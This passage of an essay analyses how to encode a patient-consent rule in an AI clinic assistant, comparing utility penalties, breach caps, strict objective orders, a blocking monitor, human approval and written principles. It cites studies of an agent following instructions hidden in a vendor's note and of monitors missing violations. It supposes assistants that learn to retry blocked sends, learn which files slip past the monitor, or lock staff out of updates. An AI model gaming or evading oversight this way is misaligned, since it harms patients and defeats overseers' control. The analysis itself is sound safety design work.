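The three numbers can't produce every behaviour, either. If U(h) favours leaving the records alone after a refusal, K must exceed the gain from sending, so sending without asking also scores below leaving the records alone. Exact ties aside, no choice of values makes U(h) favour stopping at every refusal while sending the records of patients the assistant never asked. An auditor who sees that combination knows that the assistant isn't maximizing U(h). It may well be maximizing the function that penalizes only sending after a refusal, which also has three numbers and does produce that behaviour.

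Brevity isn't enough by itself, because a short function can still be just a copy of a policy. For example, "give 1 if every action in the history is sending" is shorter than U(h), but it is the triviality function for an assistant that sends everything.

### Cases the function was not built from

A better sign of content is whether the function gives answers in cases the designer didn't have in mind. The table compares U(h) at K = 100 with the 1-or-0 copy of a policy under which the assistant asks once and respects the reply.

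| New case | Copy of the policy | U(h) |
|---|---|---|
| The telephone is down, so the assistant can't ask | Sending and waiting both score 0 | Waiting scores 0 and sending −90 |
| It has already sent one patient's records by mistake | Everything it does afterwards scores 0 | Another sending without consent still loses 90 |
| Asking needs an interpreter and costs 4 | No answer until someone extends the policy | Asking averages 2, so it asks |
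| It can recall a mistaken sending before the specialist gets it | Recalling and not recalling both score 0 | Not recalling scores −90 and recalling −100 |

The copy records which action is right but not how bad the others are, so after one mistake it gives the assistant no reason to do better than chance. U(h) gives sensible answers in the first three cases. In the third, it also shows when the clinic should stop trying, because asking is worthwhile only while it lowers utility by less than 6. Extending a few clear verdicts to patients whose replies are ambiguous was another case of the same kind.

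The fourth answer is wrong. Recalling the records takes away the 10 for delivery without cancelling the 100 for the breach, so U(h) is higher if the mistake is left alone. The penalty of 20 for each patient whose records go out without consent, which the designer added for other reasons, corrects this if it applies only when the records arrive. Not recalling then scores −110, against −100 for recalling. U(h) can give a wrong answer in a new case, which the copy can't, but this means somebody has to keep checking its answers.

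None of this contradicts the triviality proof. U(h) rules out some behavior because the designer limited its form. It is a sum of a few terms, each term counts one kind of event, and the same numbers apply to every patient. Without those limits, the designer could add a fourth term for surnames with an even number of letters, a fifth for Sundays, and so on until the function fitted whatever the assistant did.

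### Which facts a description may include

Redescribing the outcomes can make a function fit anything, just as adding terms can. Grace imagines an airline that sells someone a ticket to Paris and a ticket home, then boasts that it took their money for nothing, since they are back where they started. The traveller isn't worried. They wasted two fares if the outcome is "at home", but they got what they paid for if it is "at home after a week in Paris". Likewise, the person who swaps fruit in a circle might enjoy swapping.

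Economists face the same problem with the conditions they use to define rational choice. One standard condition is that someone who chooses an option from a set should still choose it from any subset that contains it. *Choice, Internal Consistency and Rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2011) develops a general framework for then-recent criticism of such conditions. It examines what that criticism implies for how people ought to choose and for explaining how they do choose.

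A guest at a buffet who takes a small slice of cake when a larger one is there, but leaves the small one when it is the last slice, seems to violate the condition. But "the last slice" and "a slice with another left" might be different options, in which case the guest never faces the same option twice. If every option's description includes everything else on the table, no option appears in two different sets, so the condition doesn't rule out any choices.

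A designer therefore faces a tradeoff in how to describe outcomes. If the descriptions are fixed, some rules have no utility function. Describing only where the records end up excludes the consent rule, and describing only the acts performed excludes rules like the one about the neighbour's parcel. If the descriptions may include anything, every rule has a utility function, and so does every violation of every rule.

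The function's vocabulary should be fixed before anyone looks at the behaviour. For the clinic, it consists of the fields of the consent record, the questions the assistant asked, and whether anyone could have reached the patient. Staff can explain to a patient why each of these matters. They could not do so for the number of letters in her surname, so it stays out, even if adding it would make the function match what the assistant does. The list may turn out to be too short, and the clinic may then extend it if a verdict on a patient seems wrong, but never just to make the assistant look consistent.

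No theorem determines this list. Choosing it takes the same moral judgment that produced the consent rule, so critics suspect that the utility function adds nothing to the rule.

### Gimmicks and explanations

In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick noted that someone could turn a side constraint into a goal by giving infinite negative weight to their own violations of it. He called such devices "gimmicky" and said that a careful definition of constraints would exclude them.

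Part of the charge is that a utility function can reproduce any set of verdicts. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, points out that a list of commandments can too, with one "do" or "don't" for each verdict. For the ten-step conversation, that list could run to 59,049 lines. The list is the triviality function written as a moral code, so if the function discredits utility functions, the list discredits rules as well. A sensible critic would object only to the long versions of both.

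Sachs uses the list against earnest consequentializers such as Portmore, who are attracted to the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best available outcome. A list of commandments does not rank outcomes, so its supporters can adopt Portmore's ranking, on which the permitted act always has the best outcome, and accept that idea too. If consequentializing succeeds, it therefore makes both kinds of theory more attractive. The theories then differ only in what Sachs calls a determination claim, a claim about which facts make an act right or wrong.

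Critics think the consequentialist version reverses the order of explanation. On their view, sending the patient's records is wrong because she didn't agree. The function scores sending without agreement at −90 because the designer already thought it wrong and subtracted 100, so the low score doesn't explain why it is wrong. Howard makes a closely related complaint that agent-relative theories overlook what an agent owes the victim.

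Schroeder explains what a non-consequentialist might lose, using Frances Kamm's view as one example. Kamm bases constraints on people's inviolability, the status of being someone whom others may not violate. Violating a person doesn't change whether she has that status, so penalizing each violation is different from respecting the status. The patient in the records case has the right to decide even if every system in the clinic ignores her, and subtracting 100 each time only counts how often they ignored her.

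He also quotes Woodard's objection that, to match a constraint, such a theory may have to treat an agent's own lie today as far worse than an otherwise identical lie tomorrow, which Woodard finds very hard to believe. The penalty that applies only to a breach in the present act has this feature. It works well as an instruction, but hardly anyone would say that Monday's breach is very bad while Wednesday's doesn't matter.

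Dreier would answer that much of this is a dispute about labels. In his example, John Rawls denies that equality makes an outcome good but holds that it helps make an act right. Someone else calls equality a good feature of outcomes. If equality has the same role in determining which acts are right in both theories, Dreier sees no real disagreement.

Schroeder replies with Nozick's sketch of a theory that tells people to maximize the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice one human being for others. Amounts of happiness can be traded against each other, while the constraint only sorts acts into allowed and forbidden. They differ enough to deserve different names, and the consent rule differs from the 10 for a referral in the same way.

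Kamm suggests that if people may kill to save fifty lives, the constraint itself is an absolute ban on killing to save fewer than fifty. A clinic that overrides refusals once the benefit reaches 100 could likewise have either a penalty of K = 100 or an absolute rule against sending for any benefit below 100. Both give the same verdict in every clear case. Only the penalty treats overriding a refusal as a loss that benefit can offset, and only the penalty determines how unsure the assistant may be about an ambiguous reply and still send. The clinic can treat the rule as its reason for respecting refusals and still use the penalty in its calculations.

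Portmore can't separate the two so easily, because he believes the consequentialist version. But he can answer the charge that he has the order backwards, because his Kantian explanation derives the ranking from the respect owed to the patient. He can also partly answer the gimmick charge, because his ranking gave a plausible answer about who should get the antidote, which the constraint itself doesn't settle.

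A critic can still ask why the respect owed to the patient doesn't directly forbid sending the records, without first settling which outcome the agent should prefer. Portmore answers with what he calls the teleological conception of reasons, on which someone has more reason to do one thing than another exactly when, and because, they have more reason to want its outcome. Schroeder notes that many philosophers find this unconvincing and that Portmore's defence of it rests largely on intuition. Someone who thinks the patient's refusal is reason enough to leave the records alone will see no need to compare outcomes first.

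## Choosing between a utility term and a separate constraint in an AI system

Someone who thinks a refusal is reason enough to leave the records alone can build an assistant that way, by taking the consent rule out of the score. The score then counts only the 10 for a delivered referral and the 1 for a question, and something else stops the assistant from sending records without agreement. A designer can build the rule in five ways, and only the first relies on the score alone:

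- a penalty K in the reward
- a cap on the expected number of breaches
- a separate consent objective that ranks strictly above the referral
- a program that inspects each sending and blocks it if no live record covers it
- written principles that developers use to train the model

The penalty is the simplest, so the case for the others depends partly on what a single reward can't express.

### What one reward can express

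According to the reward hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives at each step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this for Markov rewards. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories, and proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. The four policies that each keep to one direction are acceptable, but no Markov reward ranks all four above every policy that turns.

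A consent rule with a limit on quantity has the same problem. Suppose a patient agrees that the specialist may have her heart scan or her blood results, but not both. The assistant decides whether to send the scan on Monday and the blood results on Tuesday, and Tuesday's state doesn't record what happened on Monday. If holding a document earns 0, sending the scan earns m and sending the blood results earns t, then sending both earns m + t. If the three acceptable policies (sending neither, only the scan, or only the blood results) all tie, then m and t are both 0, and sending both ties with them. For sending both to score below all three, m and t must both be negative, and then the assistant does best by sending nothing. Abel and colleagues prove the general version with two states and two actions.

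The designer can fix this by adding "one document already sent" to the consent record, as a reward machine would. Noticing that the state lacks something is harder. For small environments, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that detects this. The designer lists the acceptable policies, and the algorithm returns a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

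Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but provably no single reward that works in all of them. If a company tuned an assistant's reward on one clinic's software, another clinic that buys the assistant should therefore test it again.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that if an agent's preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, some reward represents those preferences. However, that reward may depend on the entire history, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A Markov reward requires a further condition. U(h) is a history-dependent reward, and the consent record makes it computable by storing the few past facts that matter.

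In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) find that memoryless preferences lead to a reward for each step plus a factor that multiplies the value of everything after it. A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger condition. For example, a clinic might want a consent breach to halve the value of whatever the assistant does afterwards. A factor of one half expresses that directly, while a plain sum can do it only if the state records the breach.

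Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a task is just one policy that fixes an action for each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. This result is closely related to the triviality proof. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so they also require the reward to rank the imperfect policies correctly. Three of their results bear on consent.

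Their main result is that a single reward can reproduce a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum, which excludes strict priority and caps, apart from degenerate cases. Suppose one assistant averages 5 points per conversation on referrals and questions but breaches consent once in 1,000 conversations, while another averages only 2.5 and never breaches. Under strict priority for consent, the second is better. Subtracting a penalty K for each breach gives the same ranking only if K is above 2,500. If the first assistant breaches once in a million conversations, K has to exceed 2.5 million. The required K keeps growing as breaches become rarer, so no fixed K matches strict priority in every case.

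They also prove that a Markov reward can't express a curved function of another reward's total, as long as later rewards are discounted by no more than half per step. The scheme described earlier uses such a function to cap the total benefit, with each further person helped adding less, so it works only if the state counts the people the assistant has already helped.

Skalse and Abate's third result concerns modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does, such as the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state. A clinic might similarly require that records go out only in a form that the patient can still recall, and the rule about the neighbour's parcel depends on whether a call was possible. Skalse and Abate show that each modal task has an equivalent reward in any one known environment, but that no single reward works in all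 environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what could happen. To write the clinic's rule as a reward, the designer would have to list by hand every state from which a recall is impossible, and redo the list when the clinic changes its mail system.

Machines can still learn at least some of these tasks. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priority, for caps and for some modal tasks, which work without reducing the task to one number per step.

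### A cap on expected breaches

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes one reward function, and others restrict which policies it may use. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, suggests that the problems people want to solve are, more often than not, easiest to specify with several objectives. With this approach, the clinic would tell the assistant to maximize a reward of 10 for each referral minus 1 for each question, while sending the records of no more than 1% of patients without their agreement.

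The best policy under this 1% limit on breaches still defies some refusals. Always asking and respecting the answer gives an average score of 5 with no breaches. Each defied refusal adds 10 to the score and counts toward the limit. Since 40% of patients refuse, the assistant can defy one refusal in 40, which raises the average to 5.1. With 10,000 patients a year, 4,000 refuse and the assistant sends the records of 100 of them anyway. The clinic's limit permits those 100 breaches, so nothing has gone wrong with the training.

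No penalty produces this behaviour, because under a penalty the assistant defies either every refusal or none. The exception is exactly K = 10, where any mixture of defying and respecting refusals scores the same.

The cap also doesn't control which patients' refusals the assistant defies. Suppose one patient in 100 has an urgent referral worth 100. Of the 100 urgent patients in a year, 40 refuse. Defying one of these refusals gains ten times as much as defying an ordinary one, so the assistant defies all 40, and an urgent patient's refusal has no effect. The other 60 breaches come from ordinary refusals.

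Caps suit unclear replies better. In the earlier case of 10,000 unclear replies, each with a doubt of 0.8%, K = 100 led to about 80 breaches a year. If the clinic caps the expected number at 20, the assistant sends at once in 2,500 cases and asks again in the other 7,500 (assuming that a second question settles the matter). The clinic sets the expected total directly instead of working out which K leads to it. The actual number of breaches can still differ from 20, and if the assistant's estimates of doubt are ten times too low, the expected number is 200.

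In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) replace the numerical cap with a logical formula. The reward describes the agent's mission, and the formula might require a probability of at least 0.5 that the agent reaches its goal and avoids a pit on the way. Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula. At each state, it discards the actions that would push the probability below the threshold, then switches to the best remaining action if that raises the reward.

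This protects a patient who refuses. Sending her records would make it impossible to satisfy "no breach before the conversation ends", so the algorithm discards that action. As a result, the algorithm does not send records against a patient's refusal, which the 1% cap would sometimes allow.

The formula "no breach until the conversation ends" avoids two problems with the more obvious "the assistant does not send until she agrees". In this logic, "until" requires the event after it to happen, so the second formula holds only if she eventually agrees. She agrees with probability 0.6, so no policy can meet a threshold of 0.99. A threshold of 0.6 can be met, but only by an assistant that always asks, which turns the consent rule into a duty to ask.

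The algorithm also allows every action once the formula can no longer come true. If one formula covers all of a day's patients, a single mistaken sending at nine in the morning removes the restriction until closing time. The single penalty for any number of breaches had the same weakness. The clinic therefore needs a separate formula for each patient.

Makarova and Abbas prove that, without random exploration, the algorithm ends at a policy that satisfies the formula and that no single change of action can improve, though a better policy may exist. In their tests, it found the best policy in a four-state environment but got stuck at an inferior one in a six-state grid. Adding random exploration helped, but on the harder of the two formulas they tried on the grid, the best setting reached the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. An assistant that talks to patients has vastly more states, so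 these tests show that the method works as designed but give little evidence about whether it scales.

They also note that their logic derives obligations from utilities, so in theory each formula follows from some utility function over histories. But to write that function, a designer needs the formula itself to decide which histories deserve which utilities. V(h) is circular in the same way, because it counts breaches of a rule the designer has already stated.

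### Objectives in strict order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces a single reward with five separate ones. In order of priority, they cover deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact on the world, and the task itself, whose reward has an upper limit. Large gaps between the weights are meant to stop a lower objective from outweighing a higher one. Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, in a one-round model of a machine with an off switch. A further theorem bounds the probability of a violation for agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, where the objectives may be learned and slightly wrong.

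Consent isn't one of the five, so the clinic would have to decide where to rank it. It clearly belongs above the task, but whether it belongs above deference is harder to decide, because a manager may order the assistant to send the records of a patient who has refused. If deference ranks higher, the assistant obeys the manager, but if consent does, staff can't correct an assistant that wrongly believes a patient has refused. The clinic could narrow deference to orders to stop, which never conflict with the consent rule.

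A large gap between weights puts one requirement strictly ahead of another only when the agent knows what will happen. In a ten-step conversation, the assistant's score from referrals and questions lies between −10 and 10, so a weight of 21 on each breach exceeds any difference in that score, and a certain breach can never raise the total. When the assistant is uncertain, however, that weight is still only a finite penalty, K = 21. After an unclear reply, the assistant sends the referral without asking again whenever its doubt about consent is below 1/11, or about 9%.

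Ranking consent first even under uncertainty requires a lexical penalty for breaches, so even a tiny doubt about consent can stop a valuable referral. A natural fix is to treat two probabilities of a breach as equal when they differ by less than, say, 0.1 percentage points, but this leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose, for example, that a second question would halve the doubt.

| Option | Probability of a breach | Ordinary score |
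|---|---|---|
| Send now | 0.16% | 10 |
| Ask again | 0.08% | about 9 |
| Drop the matter | 0 | 0 |

Asking again beats dropping the matter, because their probabilities count as equal and asking scores more. Sending now beats asking again for the same reason. But dropping the matter beats sending now, because their probabilities differ by 0.16 points, which is too much to ignore. These preferences form a cycle, so the assistant has no best option. A designer can avoid the cycle by counting every probability below 0.1% as zero. The strict order then becomes a risk threshold, with the faults Huemer found in thresholds.

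Nayebi also proves that if attackers can modify such an agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. For a fixed number of steps, however, a fast randomized procedure can certify safety. The clinic could therefore hope to certify the assistant's safety for one conversation, but not for everything it will ever do.

### A program that blocks the sending

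The clinic can also put a program between the assistant and its outgoing mail. The program checks the consent record and blocks any message that no current entry covers. The assistant's score doesn't affect this check, so without consent, a referral that scores 1,000 is blocked just like one that scores 10.

A separate constraint can check only the information it receives. Suppose a patient agrees to have her heart scans sent to one specialist. Early in the conversation, the assistant copies her psychiatric notes into a file called "referral", along with the scans. Later it asks to send "referral" to the specialist. The recipient, type of action and date all match the consent record, but sending the file still breaches her consent.

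Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) study cases of this kind in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note, copies raw invoice rows into a report, and asks to send the report to the auditor. They built a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which files each new file came from. The monitor labels each proposed action "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and the blocking program stops any action not labeled "allowed".

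The test used 24 pairs of tasks, each with a harmful and a harmless version. Two small open models each ran every version five times.

| Model | Program | Harmful effects carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

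The monitor prevented almost nine in ten of the harmful effects and blocked a few legitimate tasks. Much of its success depended on tracking where files came from. On a separate set of prepared cases, it caught 86% of the violations that could be detected only from earlier steps. That fell to 60% without the links between files, and to 20% when the monitor kept no running record. With incomplete records of the agent's actions, it caught 64%, and blocking every "unknown" then reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%. Models far more capable than these two might find routes that the monitor doesn't record.

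The program can block the assistant's harmful actions, but it doesn't reduce how many the assistant attempts. The two models proposed just as many with the program on as with it off. This matters if the clinic keeps training the assistant on its score, because the monitor let through 7 of 120 violations on the prepared cases. If a blocked attempt loses no points, trying to send the records after a refusal scores an average of 10 × 7/120, or about 0.58, while holding them scores 0, so the assistant would learn to try every time.

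A penalty of 1 for each blocked attempt solves this, because an attempt then averages 0.58 − 0.94 = −0.36 and the assistant stops trying. Without the program, the penalty had to exceed 10. The calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are random. An assistant that learned which files get past the monitor could send those without losing the 1, so the clinic still needs K for breaches it discovers later.

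### Asking a person to approve

When the program can't decide, it can pass the question to a person, perhaps the patient herself. Hossain and colleagues tested how well people handle such questions. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
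|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states in one place what the action would do given the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The Ledger's own advantage over the log was 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The Ledger didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, and people approved 7 of 30 with either screen. The researchers didn't register their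 analysis in advance, and they warn that people who rarely see a harmful request may pay less attention than these volunteers did.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. A patient's approval on such a screen is therefore weaker evidence of valid consent than it looks, at least when the file has a complicated history.

Attention seems to be worse in daily use. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. According to a figure the paper cites, users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. The paper also describes an earlier study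 in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Two of Salerno and colleagues' recommendations apply directly to the consent record. The first is not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If a patient has approved sending her records nine times in a row, the assistant should not infer approval for a tenth. The second is to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. A patient who says no to sending her scans on Tuesday may object to the timing, to this specialist or to sharing records at all. The record described earlier stores the scope of an approval in detail but has no field for the scope of a refusal. Until she clarifies, the assistant should read a refusal broadly, because reading it too narrowly risks a breach, while reading it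 too broadly loses her a referral at most.

### Written principles

Developers can also write the rule in ordinary language and train a model to follow it. A sentence such as "do not share a patient's records without her agreement" may cover cases that nobody listed, such as when her reply is ambiguous or she is pressured to agree. But the rule comes with no threshold or proof, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal.

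D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that training an AI system on duties of this kind wouldn't necessarily make it safe. He calls a system safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and morally aligned if plausible moral rules largely guide what it does, and a system can be one without the other. He thinks the standard versions of deontology can lead a powerful system to conclusions that would be disastrous for humanity, even though deontology looks like a good target because many people accept it, logicians have formalized parts of it, and most versions forbid harming people.

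One of his routes starts from the principle, found in many theories based on rights or a social contract, that nobody may impose serious harm on a person without her consent. Everyone who is born will suffer some serious harm, and nobody can consent before being born, so some philosophers conclude that having children is wrong. An AI system that accepted this argument might expect people to use the system to create many more people, for instance by having it help them settle other planets. It would then expect to commit a vast number of wrongs.

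How an AI system acts under a moral rule depends on the rule's wording. D'Alessandro considers a rule that each agent should "ensure that she does not kill innocent people". If "ensure" means minimizing the total number of wrongs the system will ever commit, the system may have reason to disable humanity first. If it means minimizing them without committing any wrong on the way, the system can't use violence, but it might still try to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between honest persuasion and manipulation when the speaker is far more persuasive than any human.

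The clinic faces the same choice of wording. In the earlier case of Wednesday's faulty update, the instruction "ensure that you never send records without consent" gives the assistant a reason to lock the staff out of the update system on Monday. "Do not send records without consent" gives it no such reason, because it restricts only what the assistant does now. The second wording is a side constraint in Nozick's sense, and the penalty for a breach in the present act expresses that constraint numerically.

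The narrower wording answers much of D'Alessandro's argument, but not the part about persuasion, since a rule against sending doesn't cover talking. It also doesn't help if the principle itself is very broad. "Never affect anyone without their consent" would rule out nearly everything the assistant does, because each appointment it books takes a slot from patients who haven't agreed to lose it. D'Alessandro also notes that people who discover their moral theory recommends extinction usually take this as evidence against the theory, and that nobody can count on an AI system to do the same. That worry is fair for a general-purpose model that reasons from broad principles, but much weaker for a clinic assistant with a single rule about records.

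D'Alessandro considers the obvious remedy of adding absolute safety rules to a moral theory. Besides the familiar problem with small risks, he points out that a ban with a threshold gives no basis for choosing the less harmful of two forbidden acts. If a failing server will release either one patient's records or a thousand patients' records, and the assistant can choose which, the consent rule forbids both choices. A utility term with a penalty for each patient would favor releasing the one patient's records.

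### Combining the forms

D'Alessandro quotes the philosopher Barrington's list of requirements for any theory of duties under risk. The theory should forbid acts that are too likely to violate a duty, whatever the benefits, but let good consequences justify small enough risks. It should also require agents to make their violations as mild as possible, stay sensitive to small probabilities, and put higher duties before lower considerations.

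K = 100 alone satisfies the middle three in the clinic, but it fails the first and last because a benefit of 1,000 outweighs even a certain breach. The blocking program satisfies the first and last but fails the middle three. It stops a sending without a live record whatever the benefit, but it can't determine how much doubt justifies a second question or which of two forbidden releases is milder. Together they cover the list fairly well. The program controls whether a sending may go ahead, and the penalty guides the assistant's choices among the options the program allows.

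The cap is most useful outside the assistant's objective. If the clinic gives the assistant a limit of 1%, it uses the full 1%. If staff instead audit a sample of what it sends each month and suspend it when breaches exceed 0.1%, the threshold doesn't act as an allowance, as long as the assistant isn't trained to stay just under it. Written principles are for questions that neither a record nor a number can settle, such as whether "most patients agree" is information or pressure. A strict order adds little to this combination, since the program already puts consent above the task.

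The program and the penalty will sometimes give different answers. Suppose a referral is urgent, nobody can reach the patient, and the assistant thinks she would probably agree. With K = 100 and a referral worth 50, as before, the penalty favours sending the records, but the program finds no live consent record and blocks the sending. During the day, the program can pass the case to a doctor who has the authority to decide. At night there may be no doctor to ask, so the clinic has to decide in advance whether the program should hold the records until one arrives. Under this clinic's consent rule it should, so some patients who would have agreed will wait for treatment.
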